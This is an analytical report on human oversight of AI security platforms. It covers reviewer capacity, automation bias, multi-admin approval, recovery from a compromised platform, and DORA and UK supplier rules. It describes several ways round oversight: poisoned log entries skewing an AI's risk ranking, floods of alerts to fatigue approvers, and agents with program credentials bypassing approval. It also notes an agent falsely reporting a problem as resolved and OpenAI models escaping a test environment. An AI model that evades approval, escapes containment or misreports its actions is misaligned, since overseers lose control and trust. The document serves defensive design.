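Most of SENTINEL-RL's alert time is spent waiting for 25 logins to arrive, at the test stream's rate of ten a second. An intruder who tried one new computer a minute would not set off this alarm. Vallabhaneni and colleagues write that their system leads on F1, a score that combines precision with the share of attacks found, but in their results it scores 0.89 and an older system, LMDetect, scores 0.92. SENTINEL-RL does have higher precision than LMDetect.

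The 6.3-second measurement ends when the recommendation appears, before anyone has read it, although the summary describes it as a full cycle that includes human approval. If a reviewer then took six minutes, the software would account for less than 2% of the total time.

### How many people approval takes

The number of reviewers a firm needs on duty follows from the number of proposals and the time each one takes:

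people needed = proposals per hour × minutes per proposal ÷ 60

If the example firm's platform needed approval for every action, including minor ones such as quarantining an email, it might send 40 proposals an hour. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take 40 × 6 ÷ 60 = 4 people. To keep four people on duty around the clock, the firm would need about 17 employees working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness.

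Three people can review only 30 of the 40 proposals that arrive each hour, so 80 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. A new proposal will then wait two hours and 40 minutes before anyone looks at it.

A backlog may never form, because reviewers can hurry. Three people can keep up with 40 proposals an hour if they spend four and a half minutes on each instead of six, and nobody watching the queue would notice the difference. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure.

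Sending only the riskiest tenth of proposals to people reduces the load to four an hour, which takes 24 minutes, or 40% of one reviewer's time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

The other 36 actions an hour run without approval. If 1% of them were wrong, the firm would have about nine mistakes a day to find and undo, which is tolerable only if all are small and reversible. Fixed rules about the type of action and its target should therefore pick the riskiest tenth for approval. If the language model ranked its own proposals, a planted log entry that distorted its analysis of an attack could also distort its ranking of the risks.

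### Whether analysts catch the AI's mistakes

Human approval helps only if the reviewer sometimes rejects the AI's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, makes that less likely.

The best evidence from security work comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Of the analysts, 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for it, 52 worked without AI as a control group, and 59 received emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved.

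The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each queue contained one attack labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious, each with a plausible reason for the label.

| Email and verdict | Analysts wrong, with AI | Analysts wrong, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly labelled malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, correctly labelled harmless | 14% | 35% |
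| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, wrongly labelled harmless | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the two rows with a "harmless" verdict were statistically significant. When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, analysts were nearly three times as likely to miss it as analysts without AI. They had reason to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct, which was true in the experiment.

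Bono concludes that people should stop reviewing the emails that the agent classifies as harmless, which is how the product already works. Most of the large gain in productivity came from skipping those emails. On the test collection, analysts who skipped them found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. But even the biased analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had missed, which nobody would catch without review. They also raised about 2.7 false alarms per queue, or five for each of these attacks they found. Some firms would accept that ratio to review a small sample of the closed emails, if not all of them.

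For containment, mistaken "malicious" verdicts matter most because they cut off innocent employees. Bono found no sign that analysts rubber-stamped these verdicts, but they accepted about half of them with or without AI. If approvers at the example firm did no better, approval would stop only about half of the wrong isolations. This is a rough guess from five altered emails, but it is a reason not to treat approval as a guarantee.

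Studies in other fields differ on how much expertise protects people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when experts worked in their own field, and stronger among paid online participants who had little reason to try. A study of 27 radiologists, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a large effect even among experts. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, to establish trust, and a security platform that performed well would build trust in the same way over months.

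People can also trust AI too little. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with security advice when it came from an AI, although those with more security expertise tended to agree with it. Security staff express similar caution. Most of the 25 interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reject language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks, and over-reliance is a central concern. But people who say they distrust AI may still accept its verdict at the end of a long shift.

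### Alert fatigue and approval fatigue

Security staff often complain that false alarms wear them out and make them miss real attacks. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) only partly supports this. Its 51 participants, recruited mainly at a university, judged 50 "impossible travel" alerts much like the payroll clerk's. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

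The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes against 13.4. The median precision of its decisions was also lower, at 0.33 against 0.80. But the groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

Precision fell mostly because the second group saw a higher proportion of false alerts. Participants who saw 25 real and 25 false alerts caught 78% of the real ones on average and wrongly escalated roughly 20% of the false ones. At the same error rates, someone who saw seven real and 43 false alerts would have a precision of about 0.39, close to the second group's average of 0.42. The second group therefore did not clearly judge individual alerts less accurately. The session also lasted only an hour, too short to show much about fatigue over a year.

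Some evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the requests they accept, comes from AI agents used outside security. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

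An attacker could produce this fatigue deliberately. At the example firm, an intruder could set off dozens of minor alarms to fill the approval queue and hide the one important request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* says researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate such attacks, along with harmless-looking summaries that exploit reviewers' trust in automation.

Long use of automation may also erode the skill that reviewers need. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The better a machine works, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. The paper draws on research in many fields and reports no new experiment, but its argument fits a security team whose junior staff have never investigated an alert without AI.

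### What makes a review real

Reviewers need evidence independent of the AI's own account, because its explanations can make them more likely to accept its mistakes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations misled participants without AI experience into trusting a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those with experience.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion used in a working security operations centre. It collects records from several systems and drafts a report, and the analyst then makes the decision. Two researchers who worked in the centre used it first, and experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months of the study. The companion saves a lot of repetitive searching, but an analyst who reads only what it collected cannot see what it left out. In the payroll clerk's case,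 the approval screen should link to the original sign-in record and, ideally, show the clerk's phone number.

The request should also describe the effect of the action. An approver can judge a request that reads "Isolate the payroll server; 240 people are using it now," but not one that gives only the server's code name.

Reviewers also need time. Allowing six minutes per proposal is useless if managers reward people for taking three. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and adding deliberate friction at important moments, for example by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's verdict. This extra step would slow each review, so it suits the riskiest tenth of proposals better than the rest.

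Authority to refuse matters because refusing is usually harder than approving. An analyst who wrongly rejects a containment action has let an attacker continue, while one who approves a mistaken action can blame the platform. The firm should state in writing that a reasoned refusal is acceptable, and it should give the approver the power to stop the agent, not just comment on it. None of these experiments measured how much this authority helps.

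The firm can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting proposals it knows to be wrong. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) presents a free tool that does something similar for detection. It inserts synthetic attacks into the traffic that a security operations centre monitors, without telling the analysts when, and compares their reports with those attacks. In a test with 124 students, the tool correctly distinguished a well-configured centre from a badly configured one. The test showed that planted cases can measure performance, but it did not show that they improve it.

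At four proposals an hour, the example firm's reviewers see about 2,880 in a 30-day month. If the firm made 1% of these deliberate errors, it would have 29 test cases, such as a proposal to isolate the payroll server because of its nightly backup. The gateway would discard any test proposal that a reviewer accepted. One month of tests would give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers approve wrong proposals. If they approved nine of the 29, or 31%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 51%. The firm would need several months of results to compare teams. The tests might also keep reviewers alert, because people who have not seen a wrong proposal for months will probably stop looking for one.

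### A second administrator

The most destructive commands need a second administrator's approval, because an attacker may be using even a careful reviewer's account. Microsoft's *Multi-Admin Approval* describes this second approval as protection against a compromised administrative account.

In Microsoft's Intune, it works in three steps:

1. An administrator requests a protected change, such as wiping a device, and gives a business reason.
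2. A different account, belonging to a designated group of approvers, accepts or rejects the request.
3. If the approver accepts, the first administrator returns to complete the request, and only then does Intune apply the change.

CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* sets out this procedure for reviewing a request.

After the Stryker attack, CISA urged firms to follow new advice from Microsoft on securing Intune. The advice calls for a second approval before anyone wipes devices or changes applications, scripts, configurations or administrators' roles. It also tells firms to limit which users and devices each administrator can act on, so that one account cannot reach the whole company. Recast Software, which sells device-management tools, points out that controls on wiping alone leave other options open, since an attacker may try to "retire" devices,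 which removes them from management, or send them a malicious script.

An intruder can still defeat the arrangement with a stolen account that can create its own approver. According to the unnamed source on the Stryker attack, the intruder created a new Global Administrator. Recast Software's instructions place the approvers in a group in Microsoft's identity system, and an intruder who can edit that group could presumably add a second account and use it to approve the wipe. Microsoft lets firms require approval for changes to Intune roles and approval policies, but the firm also has to protect the group and should put different people in control of it.

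Recast Software warns that the approval feature has weaknesses where a program acts with its own permissions instead of a signed-in administrator's. The attackers in the ConnectWise case signed in with a program's credential. An AI agent with such permissions might therefore bypass a control that human administrators have to follow, and the firm should test this before relying on the feature.

The software also checks for two accounts, not two people. One administrator with two accounts on the same laptop satisfies the requirement, and so does an intruder on that laptop. If each account has a 2% chance of theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, an intruder gets both in 0.04% of years. If a quarter of thefts take both accounts for a shared reason, such as a compromised laptop, the formula for common-cause failure gives:

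0.25 × 2% + (0.75 × 2%)² = 0.52%

That is about a quarter of the risk with a single account, but 13 times the independent figure. Giving the two administrators separate machines and login keys would remove much of that increase.

### When there is no time to ask

The main argument against requiring human approval is that attackers move too fast. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells automated response, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first system they compromised to another, a measure called breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds, which is too short for any reviewer to intervene. The average breakout was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (SecurityBrief US, 2026) reports that in one case attackers began stealing data within four minutes of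 getting in.

AI attack toolkits have since strengthened the objection. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned about ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI and similar toolkits, which use language models to automate stages of an attack (*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, 2026). CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts (Otto, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, 2026).

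Some in the industry conclude that people must hand security decisions to AI. In *The Defender's Dilemma*, Aubley (2026) calls autonomous AI "essential", arguing that older approaches cannot keep pace.

CISA's alert says that the toolkits increase the speed and scale of attacks but use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses. It advises firms to designate authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Those users are people, though a firm could reasonably apply the same idea to an AI agent. The firm would decide in advance, with time to test, when isolating a laptop is acceptable, so that nobody has to make that decision during an attack.

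The toolkits also have a weakness that helps defenders. According to Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, attackers who use them give up stealth for speed. CISA recommends watching for the resulting bursts of activity. A simple count of failed logins might catch such an attack early, without subtle judgement.

Against the average attacker, approval can still work if someone is on duty and the queue is empty, because a six-minute review is well under the 29-minute breakout time. But breakout time starts when the intruder gets in, so a detection that takes 20 minutes leaves only nine. If three reviewers receive 40 proposals an hour, they fall behind, and after about 70 minutes the wait plus the review exceeds 29 minutes. The queue then makes a firm that requires approval for everything too slow even for ordinary attacks.

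The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave more cautious advice on 24 July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It expects agentic AI to become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but wants humans to approve high-impact or sensitive actions and to be able to interrupt or halt agents and review and reverse what they do. Much like the Five Eyes guidance, it says firms should start with lower-risk uses and increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence in it grows.

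The two agencies' advice conflicts less than the public argument over speed suggests. Isolating one laptop is urgent and easy to undo, so the example firm can approve it in advance and let the agent act within seconds. Wiping every device is almost never urgent for a defender, so waiting for two people to approve it does little harm. Actions such as isolating the payroll server while ransomware is spreading towards it are harder, because both delay and error could do serious damage. For those, the firm needs someone on call at all hours who can answer within minutes, which is more realistic with a few such requests a month than with 40 proposals an hour.

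A firm can also quantify its confidence in the platform as reviews accumulate. Suppose reviewers check 300 proposed laptop isolations in a row and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the firm could be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. At 300 containment actions a year, collecting that evidence would take a year. The evidence would be only as reliable as the reviewers' attention, which is another reason to plant errors, and a major update to the platform's model would make much of it out of date.

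## Working without the platform and recovering from its failure

Human approval works only while the approvers can reach the platform and trust what it displays. If the platform crashes or an intruder takes it over, the example firm has to work without it, and how well the firm copes will depend mostly on preparations it made months earlier.

### Failing open or closed

A security function fails open if the activity it checks continues unchecked when the function stops working, and fails closed if the activity stops too. An email filter that fails open delivers every message unscanned, while one that fails closed delivers nothing. Products come with a default failure mode, which a firm may not discover until an outage.

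The choice depends on which costs more, stopped work or the attacks that get through. Let a be the chance per hour that a serious attack succeeds because the function is off, L the loss from such an attack, and C the hourly cost of stopped work. Failing open is better when:

a × L < C

Suppose failing closed would idle the example firm's 9,500 laptops and desktops at $50 an hour each, or $475,000 an hour in total, and a serious attack would cost $20 million. Failing closed is then worthwhile only if a, the chance of a serious attack while the protection is off, is above about 2.4% an hour. A firm that suffers one serious breach every fifty years has a chance of about one in 440,000 in an average hour. Switching off endpoint protection would raise that chance, but probably not 10,000-fold, so failing open is probably better for endpoints. Failing closed is better for identity checks, because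 if any password opened any account, somebody would soon notice, and a could approach 100% within hours.

| Function | If it fails open | If it fails closed | Choice for the example firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Devices run unmonitored | Nobody can work | Open, with basic protection on each device that works without the platform |
| Identity | Anyone can sign in as anyone | Nobody can sign in | Closed for new sign-ins; existing sessions last up to eight hours |
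| Email | Phishing arrives unscanned | Messages wait | Closed for four hours, then deliver text without links or attachments |
| Firewall | All traffic passes | All traffic stops | Keep the last approved rules and refuse changes |
| Cloud security | Nobody checks new settings | Applications stop | Open for running applications, closed for changes to them |

Email can fail closed for a few hours with little disruption because sending servers normally keep retrying. The eight-hour allowance for existing sessions also lets an intruder who has already signed in stay connected, so staff need a way to end sessions by hand. The firewall needs exceptions for traffic that must never stop, such as the emergency calls that Optus lost.

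These choices suit an ordinary outage. But an intruder who knows that endpoint protection fails open has a reason to crash it, so an attack is far more likely during an outage than in an average hour. Staff who see signs of an attack should therefore be able to close off one segment while leaving the other nine open.

### A platform that is down and a platform nobody can trust

A crashed platform is usually obvious, and it stops acting. The firm can switch to its fallbacks and wait for the supplier's repair. A platform that an intruder controls, or whose model has started making bad judgements, may keep acting while its console looks normal. Waiting gives the intruder more time, and the platform's records may be false.

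A platform can also stop detecting attacks without appearing to fail. Computer Weekly's *Platformisation without illusion*, an opinion article, recommends tracking data freshness, the time a signal takes to cross the platform, as well as whether the dashboard is live. The example firm could create a harmless failed login in every segment every ten minutes and have a separate system raise an alarm if the platform has not recorded it within five minutes. The article also advises simulating attacks with a tool from a different supplier, because one bug could stop a whole platform from working properly. Neither test would reveal a platform that detects everything correctly but misuses its powers, so the firm also has to compare the platform's record of its actions with a record kept by another source.

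Staff will rarely be certain that the platform is compromised, and good fallbacks let the firm act on a weaker suspicion. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving an intruder in control would cost $20 million. If taking the platform out of service for a day costs $50,000, the firm should do so once it thinks the chance of a compromise is above 0.25%. If poor fallbacks raise the cost of that day to $5 million, the threshold rises to 25%. The firm should also name in advance who may make the decision at night, since a junior analyst is unlikely to switch off the company's main defence without permission.

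### Taking a distrusted platform out of service

The order of the steps matters, because a platform that still has its credentials could undo everything else.

Staff first use the stop switch outside the platform to revoke those credentials for every connection, including those to the mail service and cloud accounts. A program that acts through a domain controller's LocalSystem account, as Microsoft's Defender does by default, has no password of its own to revoke, so staff would have to stop the program or cut its connection, which is a practical reason to give it a separate account. Staff should also look for new accounts and keys that the platform created, since the attackers in the ConnectWise case changed other applications' credentials in some organisations. Staff should leave the platform's data in place for investigators.

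Next they freeze its pending actions. Revoking a credential may not cancel a command that another system has already accepted. Management products commonly hold commands for devices that are switched off and deliver them when the devices reconnect. If 800 of the firm's devices were off during the attack, some could isolate or erase themselves days later. If the supplier's cloud holds these commands, the firm may need the supplier's help to delete them, and should find out beforehand whom to call.

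When the platform can't act, devices and firewalls switch to local rules, a fixed set that each can apply without central instructions. The firm needs a copy of these rules saved before the suspected compromise, because an intruder may have added an exemption to the current version. Local rules can block known malicious programs and flag an inbox rule that hides messages containing the word "invoice". They can't combine evidence from several functions, so the firm will miss some attacks that the platform would have caught. The firm should apply the local rules within minutes of revoking the platform's credentials, which takes practice.

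Staff then compare the platform's own log with logs that it could not alter. An action that appears in both was reported, but it may still have been a bad one. If an action appears only in the independent logs, either the platform took it without reporting it or somebody else used the platform's credentials. If it appears only in the platform's log, the platform reported something that never happened, much as the agent in Tenet's demonstration reported a problem as resolved.

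At 300 containment actions a year, the platform would have taken about 49 in the previous 60 days. Checking them at half an hour each would take about 25 hours. Changes to accounts, permissions and exemptions should be checked first, because they could let an intruder back in. Attacks that the platform missed are harder to find, since it may have closed thousands of alerts in that time. A second detection system can search the independent logs for these attacks much faster than people can.

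Staff restore damaged systems last, from backups that the platform could not reach. If they restored first, an intruder who still had access could destroy the new copies, and nobody would yet know which backups came from before the break-in. Article 12 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), as adopted by the Council of the European Union, already requires financial firms that restore backups on their own systems to use equipment "physically and logically segregated" from the source. They must also check the integrity of the data as they recover it.

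Good backups do not guarantee a fast recovery, as Stryker found. If the example firm had to rebuild all 10,000 devices at half an hour each, 20 technicians would need 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts. The firm should decide beforehand what to restore first. The identity system probably comes before the payroll server, because nobody can sign in to the server without it.

Before the platform returns to service, the supplier has to explain what went wrong and the firm has to issue new credentials. A sensible approach is to let the platform only advise for a week or two, then restore its power to act one network segment at a time. Restoring all its old permissions at once would also bring back any weakness the investigation missed.

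### What has to exist beforehand

The most basic preparation is a set of emergency accounts that work without the main identity system. The example firm might create two for each essential system, such as the domain controllers, firewalls, backup servers and cloud consoles. Each would have a long random password and a physical security key, which the firm would keep in safes at two sites. An emergency administrator account in the cloud identity service helps if the ordinary administrators are locked out, but not if the service is down, so the firewalls and backup servers need local accounts.

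Emergency accounts skip many ordinary checks, so attackers want them. Any use should set off an alarm that does not pass through the platform. The firm also has to look for circular dependencies, such as storing the combination to a safe in a password manager that staff can open only through the failed identity service. Some companies made a similar mistake with their recovery keys before the CrowdStrike outage.

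An independent log store receives records directly from devices, firewalls and the identity service, because an intruder in the platform could alter any copies it forwarded. The store should accept new entries but refuse edits and deletions for a fixed period, and its administrators should have no role in running the platform. Storage may be cheap. If each device produces 20 megabytes of records a day, 90 days of logs for 10,000 devices come to 18 terabytes, which would cost $360 a month at an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month. Software and staff to search the logs would cost much more.

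A second detection system should come from another supplier and use another developer's model, since a shared model can make both systems miss the same attacks. It doesn't need permission to contain attacks. With read-only access, it adds little to the damage an intruder could do, though the intruder could still learn a lot from its data. Covering every device might be hard to justify. At a hypothetical price of $60 per device a year, full coverage would cost $600,000 a year, while covering only the 500 servers would cost $30,000. Server-only coverage would miss attacks that stayed on laptops, although adding the sign-in records would catch some of them.

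Manual procedures have to be kept on paper or on a device that needs no company login. For the payroll clerk's account, the page would explain how to disable it directly on a domain controller, end its sessions in the mail service and remove the inbox rule. It should also list telephone numbers, because staff may have no email. Someone other than its author should test each procedure, because the author will fill in missing steps without noticing.

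Rehearsals matter because a recovery needs all of these preparations to work at once. If five preparations each have an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each has a 98% chance, the combined chance rises to 90%. DORA requires financial firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year and after substantial changes to the systems that support critical functions. All but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks and switchovers to backup systems in these tests. Selected larger firms must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years.

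Firms rarely publish the results of these rehearsals, so there is little evidence of how much faster a practised firm recovers. They can still use real failures to help decide what to test. Delta's backups for its Windows machines also ran Windows, and Optus relied on phones switching to another network. A test of the whole chain might well have revealed either weakness.

Using a fallback every day tests it constantly. Form3, a British payments company, for example, runs its services across several cloud providers at once (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The example firm could do something similar on a small scale by working from its manual procedures in one segment for one hour a month. It would work somewhat more slowly during that hour, but would learn how long each of the five functions can run without the platform.

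### DORA and the contract with a supplier

Financial regulators were dealing with concentration risk before most companies used AI agents. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, which would normally include a security platform bought from a supplier.

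Article 28 keeps the financial firm fully responsible for meeting its obligations, even when it buys in ICT services. The firm must keep a register of its ICT contracts and assess the risks before signing a new one. For services that support a critical or important function, it also needs an exit strategy for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must document and test that strategy, and identify another supplier or a way to do the work itself.

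Article 29 of DORA requires a firm, before signing a contract for a critical or important function, to consider whether it would depend on a supplier it could not easily replace, or would have several such contracts with one supplier or closely connected ones. The firm then has to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers. DORA does not ban such concentration, so a bank can choose a single platform if it has considered the alternatives.

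The Article 29 assessment takes place before a contract is signed, so it could miss later changes. If CrowdStrike and Zscaler merged, a bank that had bought from each separately would have one supplier without signing a new contract. The bank should still notice, because Article 28 requires management to review supplier risks regularly, but the Article 29 assessment would not automatically apply again.

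An exit plan is also different from a plan for a platform that can no longer be trusted. Article 30 requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves elsewhere. This helps if the supplier raises its prices or leaves the market. If an intruder controls the platform, however, the customer needs to stop using it and has minutes rather than months to find a replacement. In that case, a more useful clause in Article 30 is the one requiring the supplier to help with an incident involving its service at no extra cost, or at a price agreed beforehand. Companies outside finance could ask for the same term.

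### Oversight of critical suppliers

A single bank has little power to inspect Microsoft or Amazon, so DORA also lets regulators oversee suppliers that matter to the whole financial system. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets choose these suppliers. Their criteria include how many important institutions depend on a supplier, how hard the supplier would be to replace and how badly a large failure would affect finance. Indirect dependence through subcontractors also counts, so a model developer could qualify even if banks use its models only through other companies' products.

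According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities identified candidates from financial firms' contract registers and let those candidates respond before making final decisions. In November 2025 they designated 19 providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The overseers can demand information, carry out inspections, issue recommendations and, in certain circumstances, impose financial penalties.

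No specialist AI developer is on the list yet. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected such developers to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who jointly directs DORA oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining, but the officials gave no timetable.

The UK has a separate regime for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee them. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, but the first designations came into force on 13 July 2026, covering Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services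 and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in effect since | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Who designates suppliers | Three European financial authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
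| Main subject of oversight | How suppliers manage risks to their services for financial firms | Resilience of specific services that many financial firms rely on |

British oversight covers only specific systemic services, as Wraight reports, and financial firms remain responsible for their own suppliers. Microsoft's designation therefore doesn't by itself mean that regulators examine its security platform. None of the nine British designations covers CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks.

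The House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted faster action on AI. In January 2026, it said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury has largely done this for cloud providers. After the July announcement, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance grew, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

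It is too early to judge whether either system prevents failures. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report under DORA, published in June. A third is large enough to justify attention to suppliers, but most failures had other causes.

### Decisions inside one firm

Both sets of rules cover dependence on suppliers in finance. The example firm is not a bank, so neither imposes any duties on it. Even for a bank, they do not measure how many decisions a single system makes.

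A bank that built and hosted its own platform, and let it control all five security functions, would have no platform supplier to assess under Article 29. If it bought the functions from five suppliers instead, it would have five contracts to examine, even though a fault in any one tool might affect only one function. Read literally, the test for several contracts with one supplier would also not apply to a single contract covering all five functions, though the test for suppliers that are hard to replace might.

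DORA's general continuity rules partly fill this gap. Article 11 requires financial firms to map how their functions and systems depend on one another and to ensure that critical components have adequate backup. A supervisor could reasonably use these requirements to question a bank about a home-built platform. But a backup copy of the platform with the same model and permissions might satisfy a check for spare capacity and still make the same bad decisions.

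Supervisors have recently started to ask banks more directly about decision-making. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report from October based on six unnamed sources. American regulators are asking banks whether they use AI agents for cyber defence, what limits they set, whether people still make key decisions and how the banks would shut the agents down. In Britain, supervisors have asked the biggest banks to look again at whether they have backups that share nothing with their primary systems. Euro area banks have to map where they use AI, including through suppliers, so they can switch systems off and restart them safely. These are questions and requests, and the British authorities reportedly prefer cooperation to new rules.

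A firm could record the missing information itself by adding three columns to its list of systems: the functions each system can act on, the actions it takes without approval, and how long the firm managed without it in the last rehearsal. The example firm's platform would have all five functions in its row. If the last column were blank for a system, the firm would know to rehearse working without that system next.
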